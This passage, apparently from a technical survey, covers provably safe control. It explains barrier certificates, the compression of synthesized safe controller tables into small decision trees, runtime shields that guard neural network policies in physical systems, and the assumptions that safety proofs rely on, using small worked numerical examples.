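Exact checks can also expose errors in numerical methods. An older sum-of-squares tool found certificates for seven of eight systems, but only three passed when *LLM2Cert* checked the exact conditions. Zhu and colleagues got their certificates from a similar numerical solver, so those would be worth checking exactly too. A machine can also check the proof that the three conditions imply safety. *LLM2Cert* includes Lean proofs of such theorems, and *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) provides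 a library of them for stability.

Language models can also write branching programs, but usually without a proof. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model produced a program for Atari Pong after seven calls and about 25,000 steps of play, compared with 20 million steps for a standard reinforcement learning method. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a coding agent the environment's source code and lets it revise its program, and *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) searches for programs that control a simulated metal-rolling process. Both papers judge the programs by the reward they earn.

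| Work | Controller | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Program with polynomial tests and linear formulas | Barrier certificate from a convex solver |
| Wang and Zhu | Program with linear tests and formulas, blended at the boundaries | Reachable sets |
| Taheri and colleagues | Formulas without branches, in the published example | SMT solvers |
| *LLM2Cert* | Formulas without branches, in the published example | SMT solvers and Lean |
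| Gross | Neural network with weights written by a language model, finite environments | Model checker |
| *Code to Control* | Program written by a language model | Test runs only |

The same kind of check would work for a branching program. For a program like the one for the Duffing oscillator, an SMT solver or Lean could check the three conditions for each branch separately, then check that the invariants together cover all the starting states. A language model could propose both the branches and their certificates. The harder part would probably be finding certificates whose invariants together cover every starting state, because a single uncovered state would leave the program unproved.

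## Turning an already proven controller into a small tree

An engineer can also use a model of the environment to compute a controller that is safe by construction, usually a huge table, and then rewrite the table as a small tree. If the tree only chooses actions that the table allows, it is also safe and doesn't need to be verified again.

### From a model to a table of safe actions

Computing a controller from a model and a property is known as controller synthesis. For continuous variables, a common method divides the state space into a grid of boxes, called cells. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, describe it as follows:

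1. For each cell and each action, find all the cells that the system can reach in one step.
2. Mark every cell that contains no unsafe state.
3. Unmark any cell in which every action can lead to an unmarked cell. Repeat until nothing changes.
4. In each cell that is still marked, allow every action that leads only to marked cells.

Take the system x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u with the actions −1 and +1. Suppose that a state is unsafe if |x| is above 1.5, and that each cell is 0.5 wide. In the cell from 1 to 1.5, even the action −1 takes some states to almost 1.55, so this cell loses its mark. So does the cell from −1.5 to −1. This affects the cell from 0.5 to 1, where +1 is no longer acceptable because it takes 0.9 to 1.09, in an unmarked cell. The action −1 still keeps every state in that cell below 1. Nothing changes after that, and the result is this table:

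| Cell | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | +1 |
| −0.5 to 0 | −1 or +1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 or +1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −1 |

A controller that allows several actions in some states is called permissive. A controller stored as a table can be too large for the small computers built into machines, which may have only a few kilobytes of memory. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cruise controller from the synthesis tool Uppaal Stratego, whose table has 300,000 lines and takes up 418 MB.

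### Why the tree needs no new proof

Let C(s) be the set of actions that the table allows in state s. Synthesis guarantees that every run starting in the table is safe as long as each action comes from this set. A tree π inherits the guarantee if

π(s) ∈ C(s) for every state s in the table

because each of its runs is then one that the guarantee already covers. Schilling and colleagues contrast such trees with those distilled by VIPER, which need a separate analysis.

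Ordinary tree learning does not ensure this condition. The toy table below, for a car following another car, comes from *SOS* (2019), which studies safe, optimal and small controllers made with Uppaal Stratego.

| Distance | Velocity | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | brake |
| 3 | 20 | brake |
| 5 | 30 | brake |
| 7 | 1 | brake, coast |
| 20 | 46 | brake, coast |
| 25 | 25 | brake, coast, accelerate |
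| 45 | 70 | brake, coast |

Machine-learning practitioners usually stop splitting a tree before it fits every example and use a majority vote of the examples in each leaf. If one leaf contained all seven rows, a majority vote would allow coasting, which is unsafe in three of them. A leaf may therefore contain only actions that are allowed in every one of its rows.

The tool dtControl, which Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020), in *dtControl*, introduced, turns tables into trees under this rule. Like an ordinary learner, it looks for the test that makes the rows on each side as uniform as possible. It measures this by the entropy −Σ pᵤ log pᵤ, where pᵤ is the share of rows with label u. But it keeps splitting until the entropy of every leaf is zero. This would normally count as overfitting, because a learned tree is supposed to predict new cases. Here the table already contains every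 state that the guarantee covers, so the tree has nothing to predict. (It still gives an answer outside the table, for instance at x = 1.2 in the small example, but without any guarantee.)

Ordinary pruning is also unsuitable because it can change the tree's answers. *SOS* uses a safe version that merges two neighbouring leaves only if they share an action, and keeps only the shared actions. If one leaf allows braking and the other allows braking or coasting, the merged leaf allows only braking.

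### Choosing among the allowed actions

A tree needs two tests, at −0.5 and 0.5, to reproduce the table for x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u with all its allowed actions. But the controller only has to take one action at a time. If we choose +1 in the cell from −0.5 to 0 and −1 in the cell from 0 to 0.5, a single test at 0 is enough. This gives the two-leaf tree from earlier sections, and we now know it is safe for every start from −1 up to 1 without analyzing the tree itself.

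dtControl saves tests in the same way, by ending a branch as soon as all its rows share an action. Which action to choose can depend on where the tree splits, as in this example based on one from Ashok and colleagues:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 3 | a or c | b or c |
| y = 2 | a or c | b or c |
| y = 1 | a | b |

The first version of dtControl would choose c, the most common action, wherever possible. It would then need one test to separate the bottom row and another to separate a from b. Version 2.0 considers which actions the rows on each side of a test share, so it needs only one test, on x, with a on the left and b on the right.

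Any choice among the allowed actions preserves safety, but it may lose a guarantee that the system reaches a goal. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that we can picture as two rooms. The first room's left door leads out, and its right door leads to the second room. The second room's right door leads out, and its left door leads back to the first. The system can still get out after any one step, so a table might allow both doors in both rooms. But a tree that chooses right in the first room and left in the second sends the system back and forth forever. One solution is to allow only actions that have some chance of bringing the system closer to the goal.

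### Table and tree sizes

The next table combines results from the two dtControl papers. The third column gives the size of a tree that keeps all the allowed actions and tests one variable at a time. The last column gives the size of the smallest tree that dtControl 2.0 found when it could choose among those actions.

| System | States in the table | Nodes, all actions kept | Nodes, free choice |
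|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 271 | 253 | 7 |
| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 17,297 | 7 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 6,347 | 123 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 987 | 3 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 338,389 | 31,499 |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 913,857 | no choice available |
| Road traffic | 16,639,662 | 12,573 | 97 |

Most of the reduction comes from the freedom to choose. The table for the aircraft allows only one action per state, and its tree has nearly a million nodes. The truck's tree is also far too large to read. (The 2020 paper reports a smaller one for the truck, with 12,611 leaves and therefore 25,221 nodes, which used tests that combine several variables.)

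The heating system has heaters in only two of the ten rooms, and its seven-node tree works as two thermostats. One heater is on when the second room is at or below 20.625 degrees, and the other is on when the fifth room is. Ashok and colleagues point out that the building needs only two sensors, because the tree never uses the other eight temperatures.

A tree can be larger than its table. For a driving problem with 1,921 states, Ashok and colleagues got a tree of 2,401 nodes. This happens when a table contains so many different actions that few states can share a leaf. A possible alternative is the structure in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025), which combines trees with binary decision diagrams.

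### Safe trees that perform badly

The three-node tree for cruise control always slows the car to its minimum speed. The car never hits the one in front, but the tree does nothing to keep it close behind, which was the second aim. Similarly, a single "brake" leaf is a correct tree for the seven-row table above.

*SOS* addresses this by choosing actions for performance before building the tree. Uppaal Stratego computes the permissive safe table, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best action among those allowed, so the controller stays safe. The resulting table has one action per state, and a tree reproduces it exactly. This reduced a cruise controller from 5,931,154 table entries to 2,713 tree nodes, a controller for two heated rooms from 1,924,708 entries to 487 nodes, and one for two water tanks from 23,182 entries to a single node.

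The tree can be smaller if safe pruning removes some of the allowed actions before learning starts. The next table shows how much this worsens performance in the cruise-control problem, where a lower total distance to the car in front is better.

| Simplification before learning | Nodes | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,713 | 2,627 |
| One round of safe pruning | 1,725 | 3,618 |
| Two rounds | 1,267 | 4,240 |
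| Two rounds, and no splitting of groups under 20 rows | 1,131 | 14,039 |

The last step removes only 136 nodes but more than triples the distance, probably because it removes actions that the car needs in order to keep up.

Better tests can reduce the size without this loss. Ashok and colleagues wrote tests based on the equations of motion and got a cruise-control tree of 11 nodes that keeps every allowed action. An expert had to suggest the tests.

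### Giving up some optimality

Many planning problems involve maximizing the probability of reaching a goal or minimizing the expected cost. A model checker such as Storm returns one optimal policy, but a slightly worse policy may have a much smaller tree. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot in a slippery maze. The optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth four, while the best tree of depth two takes 13.3 steps. The paper's tool, dtPaynt, searches for the best tree of a given depth instead of copying a fixed policy. On a model with 1.5 million states, it cut a dtControl tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance.

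dtControl 2+ε, which Kinská and colleagues released in July 2026, lets the user set a limit ε on the loss. It looks for a small tree T with

|V(T) − V\*| ≤ ε

where V(T) is the value of the tree from the initial state, for example its probability of reaching the goal, and V\* is the best possible value. Before learning, the tool removes states where the choice hardly matters. These include states that the system never reaches, states where every action is allowed, and states from which the best and worst possible behaviour differ by less than ε. The losses from the last group do not add up, because the difference at the first such state already covers everything that happens afterwards. Kinská and colleagues proved that these removals keep the total loss within ε.

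The tool also prunes branches in ways that could lose more than ε, so part of its guarantee comes from checking the finished tree. Storm computes the tree's value, and the tool prunes less if the loss is too large.

In one example, a robot on a hillside slides south in 10% of its moves and must avoid obstacles on the way to a repair site. The previous version of dtControl produced a tree with 33 nodes. The new version produces an optimal tree with 21 nodes, or a tree with five nodes if ε is 0.001. The five-node tree sends the robot up to the top edge, right to the corner and then down, with a small risk that it slides into an obstacle on the way up.

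Kinská and colleagues tested 38 problems, most with between 40,000 and 500,000 states, and for each kept the smallest tree from 12 settings of the tool. With ε = 0.01, 30 of the trees had at most 15 nodes. With ε = 0.000001, 28 did, but with ε = 0 only 15 did, partly because rounding problems made some models impossible to handle exactly.

With ε = 0.01, 18 of the trees had a single node. Such a tree always takes the same action, or a random one when that action is unavailable. This can work because some problems are easier than their tables suggest. In one resource-sharing protocol, the goal is reachable with certainty from every reachable state, and a tree of 171,373 nodes shrank to one.

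An ε of 0.01 can be too loose for a safety property. If the best policy never crashes, a tree that crashes in 1% of runs still meets the condition. An engineer who needs certainty would have to set ε to 0 or use a table in which every allowed action is safe.

### From small problems to large ones

Some models are too large to solve but have small versions that are easy to solve. *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) solves a few small versions, learns one tree from their optimal policies and uses it on the large version. In a simple example, the system has to pass through k blocks with two positions each, and should always take action a at the first position and action b at the second. A tree with one test, learned from a single block, is optimal for any k, while a table needs 2k + 3 rows.

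This is ordinary generalisation, so no guarantee carries over to the large problem. The value of the tree has to be computed again there. A model checker can do this if the model under the fixed policy is small enough, and otherwise simulated runs can give an estimate. The new check is necessary, as these results show:

| Problem | Best possible | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 34 philosophers who share forks: highest chance that one eats | not computed | 1 |
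| Pac-Man: lowest chance of a crash within 200 steps | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Five stations on a network: highest chance that all send without a collision | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Mars rovers: highest chance of success, with changed probabilities | 0.67 | 0.20 |

Azeem and colleagues got nearly optimal trees in 13 of 21 cases. Storm ran out of resources on the version with 34 philosophers, but the tree achieves a probability of 1, so it is optimal. In Pac-Man, a policy for surviving a few steps contains no information about how to survive for longer. The network tree does not take the additional stations into account, because the small versions had no variables for them. The rover tree cannot adapt to the changed probabilities, because they are not part of the state.

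### What the free guarantee requires

The tree's inherited guarantee can be no stronger than the one the synthesis provides. With continuous variables, the main difficulty in synthesis is that the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. A coarser grid needs less computation, but it may not yield a controller at all. Suppose the small example had only two cells, from −1.5 to 0 and from 0 to 1.5. Both contain states from which neither action prevents a violation, so both lose their marks and the table is empty, although a safe controller exists for every start from −1 to 1.

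Brorholt and colleagues state that the guarantee carries over from cells to real states if the grid model includes every move between cells that the real system can make. Finding all of these moves is hard for complicated systems, so their tool, Uppaal Coshy, simulates a limited number of states from each cell and may miss some moves. Suppose that in the small example we tested only the left end of each cell. In the cell from 1 to 1.5, the action −1 keeps x = 1 at exactly 1, so the cell would look safe. But from 1.4 the state moves to 1.44, 1.484 and then 1.532, which is unsafe. Coshy spreads its samples over the whole cell, and its users can test the result statistically, but neither step proves that the result is safe. Coshy then converts the table into an equivalent tree, which reproduces any mistakes in the table.

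The synthesis in *SOS* is more rigorous. It computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each variable, rounds them outwards to whole numbers and requires every state within them to be safe, including states reached between control steps. For cruise control, this lengthened the list from 1,790,034 to 5,931,154 entries, but the final tree became slightly smaller.

A test in the tree that combines several variables can give the right answer at every grid point and still cut through a cell, so that some states in the cell get an action meant for a neighbouring cell. The controller can avoid this by rounding each measured state to its grid point before using the tree.

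Finally, the model may be wrong. When Ashok and colleagues reduced the cruise controller to a few nodes, they noticed that it braked when the car in front was far away. The cause was an error in the model that had gone unnoticed in the huge table.

Distillation can start without a model, but proving safety over whole runs requires one anyway, so this is not much of an advantage. More importantly, distillation does not need a grid. It can produce a tree for a system with a dozen variables, where a fine grid would be impossibly large, though the tree may then fail verification. Barrier certificates also avoid the grid, but someone has to find one. Schilling and colleagues note that for nonlinear systems it is generally unclear how to obtain a controller that is safe by design. For a system with two or three variables and a reliable model, it makes sense to try synthesis first because the tree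 it produces needs no repair.

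## Keeping the neural network and guarding it with a verified program

A neural network often performs better than a verified program that could replace it. An engineer can therefore let the network choose actions and use the program as a shield, which overrides an action only when it might lead to danger.

### The shield rule

The shield consists of a program P, an inductive invariant φ for that program (which the search for the program also produces) and an environment model f. Zhu and colleagues apply the following rule in every state s:

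1. Ask the network for its action u, and predict the next state s′ = f(s, u).
2. If s′ lies in φ, take the action u.
3. Otherwise, take the program's action P(s).

In the system x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u, the two-leaf tree can serve as the program and [−0.95, 0.95] as its invariant. Suppose the network outputs +1 at x = 0.945. The next state would be 1.1395, which is unsafe, so the shield plays the tree's action −1 instead and the state moves to 0.9395. At x = 0.5, the action +1 leads to 0.65, so the shield allows it, although the tree would have played −1.

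To see that the combination is safe, suppose that the run is in φ at step t.

- If the shield takes the network's action, it has just checked that the next state is in φ.
- If the shield takes the program's action, the next state is in φ because φ is an inductive invariant of the program.

The run is therefore still in φ at step t + 1. A run that starts in φ stays there forever, and φ contains no unsafe state.

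This proof holds for any network, even an enormous, badly trained or random one, so an engineer can retrain the network without a new proof. The program doesn't have to resemble the network either, although a poor match may cause more interventions. But the run has to start in φ, because the program has no guarantee elsewhere. The prediction in the first step also has to be right, which depends on the accuracy of the environment model.

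### Interventions and failures

Zhu and colleagues tested shields on 15 systems, simulating 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each. On seven systems, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The table shows the other eight, and its last two columns give the average number of steps until the system settles.

| System | Failures without shield | Interventions | Extra running time | Shielded network | Program alone |
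|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart and pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 | 8.7% | 375 | 644 |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 3.2% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with a filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

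The shields prevented every failure and rarely intervened. On the pendulum, the shield overrode about one decision in 77,000. Even on the oscillator, which has 18 state variables, the shield overrode fewer than 2% of decisions.

The benefit of keeping the network depends on the system. The program alone typically needed about a third more steps to settle than the shielded network, but for a small electric motor it needed only 3% more. In a case like the motor, deploying the program by itself may be simpler.

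Interventions can far outnumber failures because the shield may have to correct the same error many times. Suppose that in the one-variable system the network always outputs +1, starting from x = 0. Without a shield, x reaches 0.949 after seven steps and 1.144 after eight, which counts as one failure. With the shield, the tree takes over at 0.949 and slowly brings x down. The shield overrides the network 16 times in a row before x is low enough to allow +1. One step later x is back at 0.941, and the shield starts overriding the network again.

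Zhu and colleagues saw this pattern in the eight-car platoon, where the network often repeated its unsafe action immediately after a correction. They found that all the interventions in the platoon were necessary, while 74% of those on the oscillator prevented an unsafe decision. They attribute the unnecessary ones to the heavy penalty for unsafe states in the search for the program. The network made so many unsafe decisions that the search favoured a cautious program over one that closely resembled the network.

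A new shield can also intervene often when it adapts an old network to a changed environment. After Zhu and colleagues put an obstacle in the self-driving car's way, the network failed in 203 of 1,000 runs. They found a suitable shield in 392 seconds, but it had to intervene 108,320 times because the network had never learned to avoid the obstacle.

### Making a shield less cautious

A shield can block harmless actions if its invariant leaves out states from which the program would be safe. At x = 0.8, the action +1 leads to 0.98. The shield blocks this action because 0.98 is outside [−0.95, 0.95], although the tree could bring the system back from there. The larger interval [−1, 1] is also an inductive invariant of the tree. With it, the shield would allow +1 at every x from 0 up to 0.818, instead of only up to 0.773.

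A higher-degree polynomial invariant can cover a larger set of states but takes longer to evaluate. In a separate experiment with many more interventions, Zhu and colleagues raised the degree from four to eight. On the pendulum, this cut interventions by 24% and hardly changed the running time. On the self-driving car, it cut them by only 4%, and the extra running time rose from 7% to 27%.

Another option is to keep the small invariant but allow the network to leave it briefly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) allows an action if a backup controller could then return the system to the invariant within a fixed number of steps, without passing through an unsafe state. In the example, the tree takes ten steps to bring x from 0.98 back to 0.948, so a shield that looks far enough ahead would allow +1 at 0.8. However,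 the shield then has to predict many steps at each decision instead of one.

Aegis, the method of Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, does without both the prediction and the polynomial. Its shield compares the network's action u with the action K of a linear program, and plays K if the two differ by more than a threshold λ. For a quadcopter with angle η and angular velocity ω, the whole shield is:

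> K = −0.48η − 1.29ω; if |u − K| > 0.59, play K; otherwise, play u

Shi and colleagues compared Aegis with the method of Zhu and colleagues on four systems, again over 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. Both methods prevented all failures. The table gives averages over the four systems.

| | Zhu and colleagues' method | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Extra running time | 10.5% | 5.0% |
| Extra memory | 2.66 MB | 0.61 MB |
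| Interventions | 609 | 384 |
| Time to find the shield | 286 s | 65 s |

Most of the reduction in interventions came from the cart and pole, where they fell from 1,941 to 1,133. On the other three systems they fell by 10% to 22%. The shield also slowed the quadcopter, which settled in 10.5 steps with the network alone, 15.75 with the shielded network and 19.3 with the linear program. The shield removed more than half of the network's speed advantage over the linear program.

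Aegis gives a weaker guarantee. Shi and colleagues prove that the linear program is safe, but only for a linear approximation of the environment. They choose λ by simulating the shielded network and looking for a value that gives no violations and few unnecessary interventions. The shielded network has therefore been tested but not proved safe.

A proof may be possible for a small enough λ. In the one-variable system, let K = −2x, so that the program alone gives x′ = 0.9x. The shield lets the network deviate from K by at most λ, so

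|x′| ≤ 0.9|x| + 0.1λ

If λ is at most 1, then |x| ≤ 1 implies |x′| ≤ 1, and the shielded system is safe whatever the network does. With λ = 1.2, a network that always adds 1.2 to K would take the state from 0.95 to 0.975, 0.998 and then 1.018, which is unsafe. Simulations might miss this if the simulated network rarely deviates that far.

### Updating the shield during training

A shield can also prevent failures during training, when a learner tries many bad actions. But *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) points out that a shield designed before training may hold the learner back. Its method, REVEL, updates the shield as the network learns.

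REVEL uses worst-case dynamics, a function that returns a set containing every state that could follow an action. The shield allows the network's action only if this whole set lies in the invariant. Suppose a disturbance can shift x by up to 0.004 in either direction at each step. At x = 0.77, the action +1 leads to somewhere between 0.943 and 0.951, so the shield with the invariant [−0.95, 0.95] blocks it.

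The user supplies a first program and its invariant. Each round of training then has three steps:

1. **Lift.** A neural network learns to imitate the current program. The program and its invariant guard this network.
2. **Update.** Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the network, while the program and the invariant stay the same.
3. **Project.** REVEL searches for a new safe program that imitates the guarded network as closely as possible, and computes an invariant for it.

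REVEL never has to verify a network. The first two steps change only the network, and the shield's safety proof holds for any network. In the third step, the verifier checks only the new program. Otherwise, REVEL would have had to verify a network in every round, and the network verifiers of the time could not verify even one network from Anderson and colleagues' experiments within half an hour.

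The programs are piecewise linear, with regions defined by linear tests. In the projection step, REVEL repeatedly splits a region in two and fits a new formula to each part. It first finds a range for each coefficient such that every formula within these ranges is provably safe. It then adjusts the coefficients to imitate the guarded network, and moves them back if they leave the ranges.

In the one-variable system without a disturbance, the formula u = −kx gives x′ = (1.1 − 0.1k)x, so every k from 1 to 21 keeps |x| from growing. If k is 2 and imitation would change it to 0.5, REVEL would use 1 instead. Finding all safe formulas at once is usually too hard, so in practice REVEL computes a smaller range around the current formula and recomputes it after every adjustment.

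Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control tasks. For each task, they wrote the worst-case dynamics by hand and enclosed any nonlinear function between linear bounds. They compared REVEL with DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to which they added a penalty for unsafe states, and with CPO, which tries to limit safety violations during training. Neither method guarantees safety. The table gives the average number of violations per training run for these two methods, and the time REVEL spent on its network and on its shield.

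| Task | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO | REVEL, network | REVEL, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 1,900 s | 5,315 s |
| Noisy road | 1,130 | 8,526 | 962 s | 12,793 s |
| Noisy road in two dimensions | 107 | 0 | 935 s | 25,514 s |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 1,292 s | 113 s |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 1,097 s | 56 s |
| Car racing | 4,956 | 22 | 4,361 s | 15,892 s |

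DDPG and CPO each violated safety on eight of the ten tasks. REVEL's proof rules out violations, and its policies performed about as well as DDPG's, or better, on seven tasks. Guaranteeing safety took extra computing time. On all tasks except the pendulum and cruise control, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its time finding safe programs.

To test whether updating the shield helps, Anderson and colleagues also ran a version of REVEL that always keeps the first shield. The full version did better on four of the ten tasks, and much better on the mountain car and the noisy road, but showed no clear improvement on the other six. In a task with an obstacle, the fixed shield produced a path with a sharp bend where it intervened, while REVEL's path was smooth.

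Anderson and colleagues also proved a regret bound, which limits how much worse REVEL's programs are than the best possible program. The expected average cost of the programs from T rounds exceeds the cost of the best one by at most the order of

σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ

Here σ measures the noise in the training updates, ε is the largest error in the projection step, and β is the bias from sampling. L limits how quickly the slope of the cost can change, and ζ is the largest probability that the shield intervenes. More training reduces only the 1/T term. Frequent interventions make the bound worse because the network learns little from actions it did not choose.

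The bound assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, so every local minimum is also a global one. It also assumes that the guarded policies form a bounded space in which policies can be added and scaled, and that any action a policy might take has a fixed minimum probability. Convexity usually fails in reinforcement learning, so the bound usually doesn't apply to real tasks. The bound is also for the programs, while REVEL's final policy is a guarded network. The safety proof doesn't depend on any of these assumptions.

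### When the environment is partly unknown

REVEL assumes fixed worst-case dynamics, so very conservative bounds make the shield very conservative too. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, by Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), describes shields that allow more actions as measurements reveal how the environment behaves.

One of the examples is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. At position x and speed v, the shield lets it accelerate at rate A for the next T seconds only if

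x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b) ≤ e

The first three terms give the train's position after T seconds, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop, braking at rate b. Suppose v is 20 metres per second, A is 1 metre per second squared and T is one second. If the brakes are guaranteed to achieve only b = 0.5, the train needs 461.5 metres of free track before it may accelerate. If measurements show that b is at least 1, it needs only 241 metres.

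Feng and colleagues prove the shield safe in advance for every value of such bounds, so the train doesn't need a new proof while it is moving. They also require that a tighter bound never makes a safe state count as unsafe. Because the bounds come from noisy measurements, the final guarantee is probabilistic.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, a 2026 paper, updates the shield's safe set in a similar way. The method proposes new sets while the agent learns, but a new set replaces the old one only if it passes a certification test on separate data.

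Goodall's method learns the whole environment model from data. It uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The shield computes regions that should contain the next states with high probability. It allows an action only if all of these regions are safe and the backup controller brings the last one into the invariant. The risks at each step add up, so with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps is only 90%. The guarantee also assumes that the uncertainty estimates are accurate, and some violations occurred early in training, when the estimates were inaccurate.

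### Shields that allow some risk

In an environment that involves chance, preventing every failure may be impossible. A common kind of shield therefore allows an action if the probability of a later failure, assuming the safest actions follow, is below a threshold. The total risk can still be high when the threshold is low, because risk accumulates over many steps. For example, a policy that takes an independent 1% risk at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of failing.

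*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) addresses this problem. A bound on total risk covers every way a run could develop, but the shield observes only the run that happens. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about all the others. The paper's less cautious shields give the same guarantee and allow more actions, up to the point where allowing any more would break it. However, they may have to store many past histories and the actions allowed after each.

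Shields for finite environments are often huge tables, which are as hard to read as the networks they guard. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain such a shield with several small decision trees instead of one large one. In their example, a car is 4 metres from an object and the shield does not let it keep its speed:

- The first tree classifies the situation as critical, which means that some actions are too risky, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.
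- The second tree covers only such critical situations, and shows that below 5 metres the car has to brake.
- A third tree shows what would happen otherwise. If the car kept its speed, it would soon be 2 metres from the object, and then even braking could not prevent a collision.

These trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield. They show which actions the shield allows, but not why the network chooses one allowed action over another.

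### Does a shield only move the burden of proof?

Marzari and colleagues object that methods that combine a learned policy with a safety certificate "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". Someone still has to prove the certificate correct, and the proof requires a model of the environment.

Verifying the program can still be much easier than verifying the network. The network for the eight-car platoon has 1,200 neurons, but Zhu and colleagues only had to verify a single linear formula. REVEL likewise checks linear formulas instead of a network whose verification did not finish in half an hour, although these checks still take up most of REVEL's time.

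The objection is stronger when the certificate is itself a neural network, because the engineer must then verify a network again. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) reduces this work by having a monitor check the certificate while the system runs. If a check needs 100 points along each of six variables, checking the whole state space takes 100⁶, or a trillion, points, while checking along one run takes about 100. The exact run is not known in advance, so the monitor checks a small region that contains every state the system could soon reach. If the certificate fails there, the monitor raises an alarm and can trigger a fail-safe, such as stopping the vehicle.

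This saves work before deployment, but the engineer cannot know in advance how often the monitor will trigger the fail-safe. The fail-safe must also be safe whenever the monitor triggers it, so some of that work remains.

A proof that is easy to find may also come with an invariant too small to be useful. Goodall tested a version of the cart-pole task that rewards the cart for moving at a target speed. With the shield, the average return was 31 and no run failed. With CPO, the return was 152 and 2% of runs failed. With another method without a guarantee, the return was 171 and 19% of runs failed.

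The loss of performance was even clearer for a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables, which earns reward for staying upright and for hopping forward. The verified invariant around its standing position was so small that the shield intervened at every step. The robot stood for all 1,000 steps but earned no reward for hopping, because the network never controlled it.

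## What a proof covers once the tree is deployed

A safety proof shows that if the real system meets every condition the proof assumes, no run becomes unsafe. The proof for the system x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u with its two-leaf tree assumes eight conditions. The table lists them roughly in the order they tend to fail, although the order varies between systems.

| Condition | What the proof assumes in the small example |
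|---|---|
| Environment model | The next state is 1.1x + 0.1u |
| Disturbances | There are none |
| Starting states | x is between −0.95 and 0.95 |
| Horizon | No limit |
| Time between control steps | Only the states at the control steps matter |
| Measurement | The tree receives the exact value of x |
| Arithmetic | Nothing is rounded |
| Property | A state is unsafe only if \|x\| is above 1 |

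### A wrong coefficient

An engineer would have to estimate the coefficient 1.1 from measurements of a real machine. Suppose the true value is 1.12.

| Step | x if the coefficient is 1.1 | x if it is 1.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.945 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 0.933 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 0.927 | 1.017 (unsafe) |

The proof covered unlimited time, yet the system is unsafe at the fourth step. The tree pushes in the right direction throughout, but with the larger coefficient, even its maximum push is too weak to offset the growth when x is above 0.833.

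We can repair the claim by proving it for a range of coefficients on a smaller starting set. Let the coefficient a be anything from 1.09 to 1.12, and let runs start in [−0.8, 0.8]. If x is above 0, the next state is ax − 0.1. This is more than −0.1 and at most

1.12 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.796

The same holds for negative x with the signs reversed, and x = 0 moves to 0.1. No run can leave [−0.8, 0.8], even if the coefficient changes at every step.

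The proof now covers fewer starting states. In general, [−c, c] is an inductive invariant for every coefficient between 1 and 1 + 0.1/c, as long as c is at least 0.1. The original set, with c = 0.95, works only for coefficients up to 1.105. To allow a coefficient of 1.2, we would have to shrink the set to [−0.5, 0.5]. REVEL's worst-case dynamics work on the same principle.

If the machine changes by more than the proof allows, it needs a new proof. When Zhu and colleagues added 0.3 kg to their simulated pendulum, the unshielded network failed in 77 of 1,000 runs, and finding a new program and certificate took 581 seconds. When they lengthened the pendulum by 0.15 metres instead, the network failed in 76 runs and the search took 483 seconds. These searches were quick, but someone has to notice the change before starting one.

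### Disturbances and approximation errors

With a disturbance d, such as wind, the small example becomes

x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u + d

On [−0.95, 0.95], the proof still holds if |d| is at most 0.005. On [−0.8, 0.8], it holds if |d| is at most 0.02, or at most 0.004 if the coefficient may also be as high as 1.12.

The bound on d is an assumption. Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating it by fitting a normal distribution to observations. But a normal distribution has no largest value, so a bound estimated this way, and any proof that uses it, holds only with some probability.

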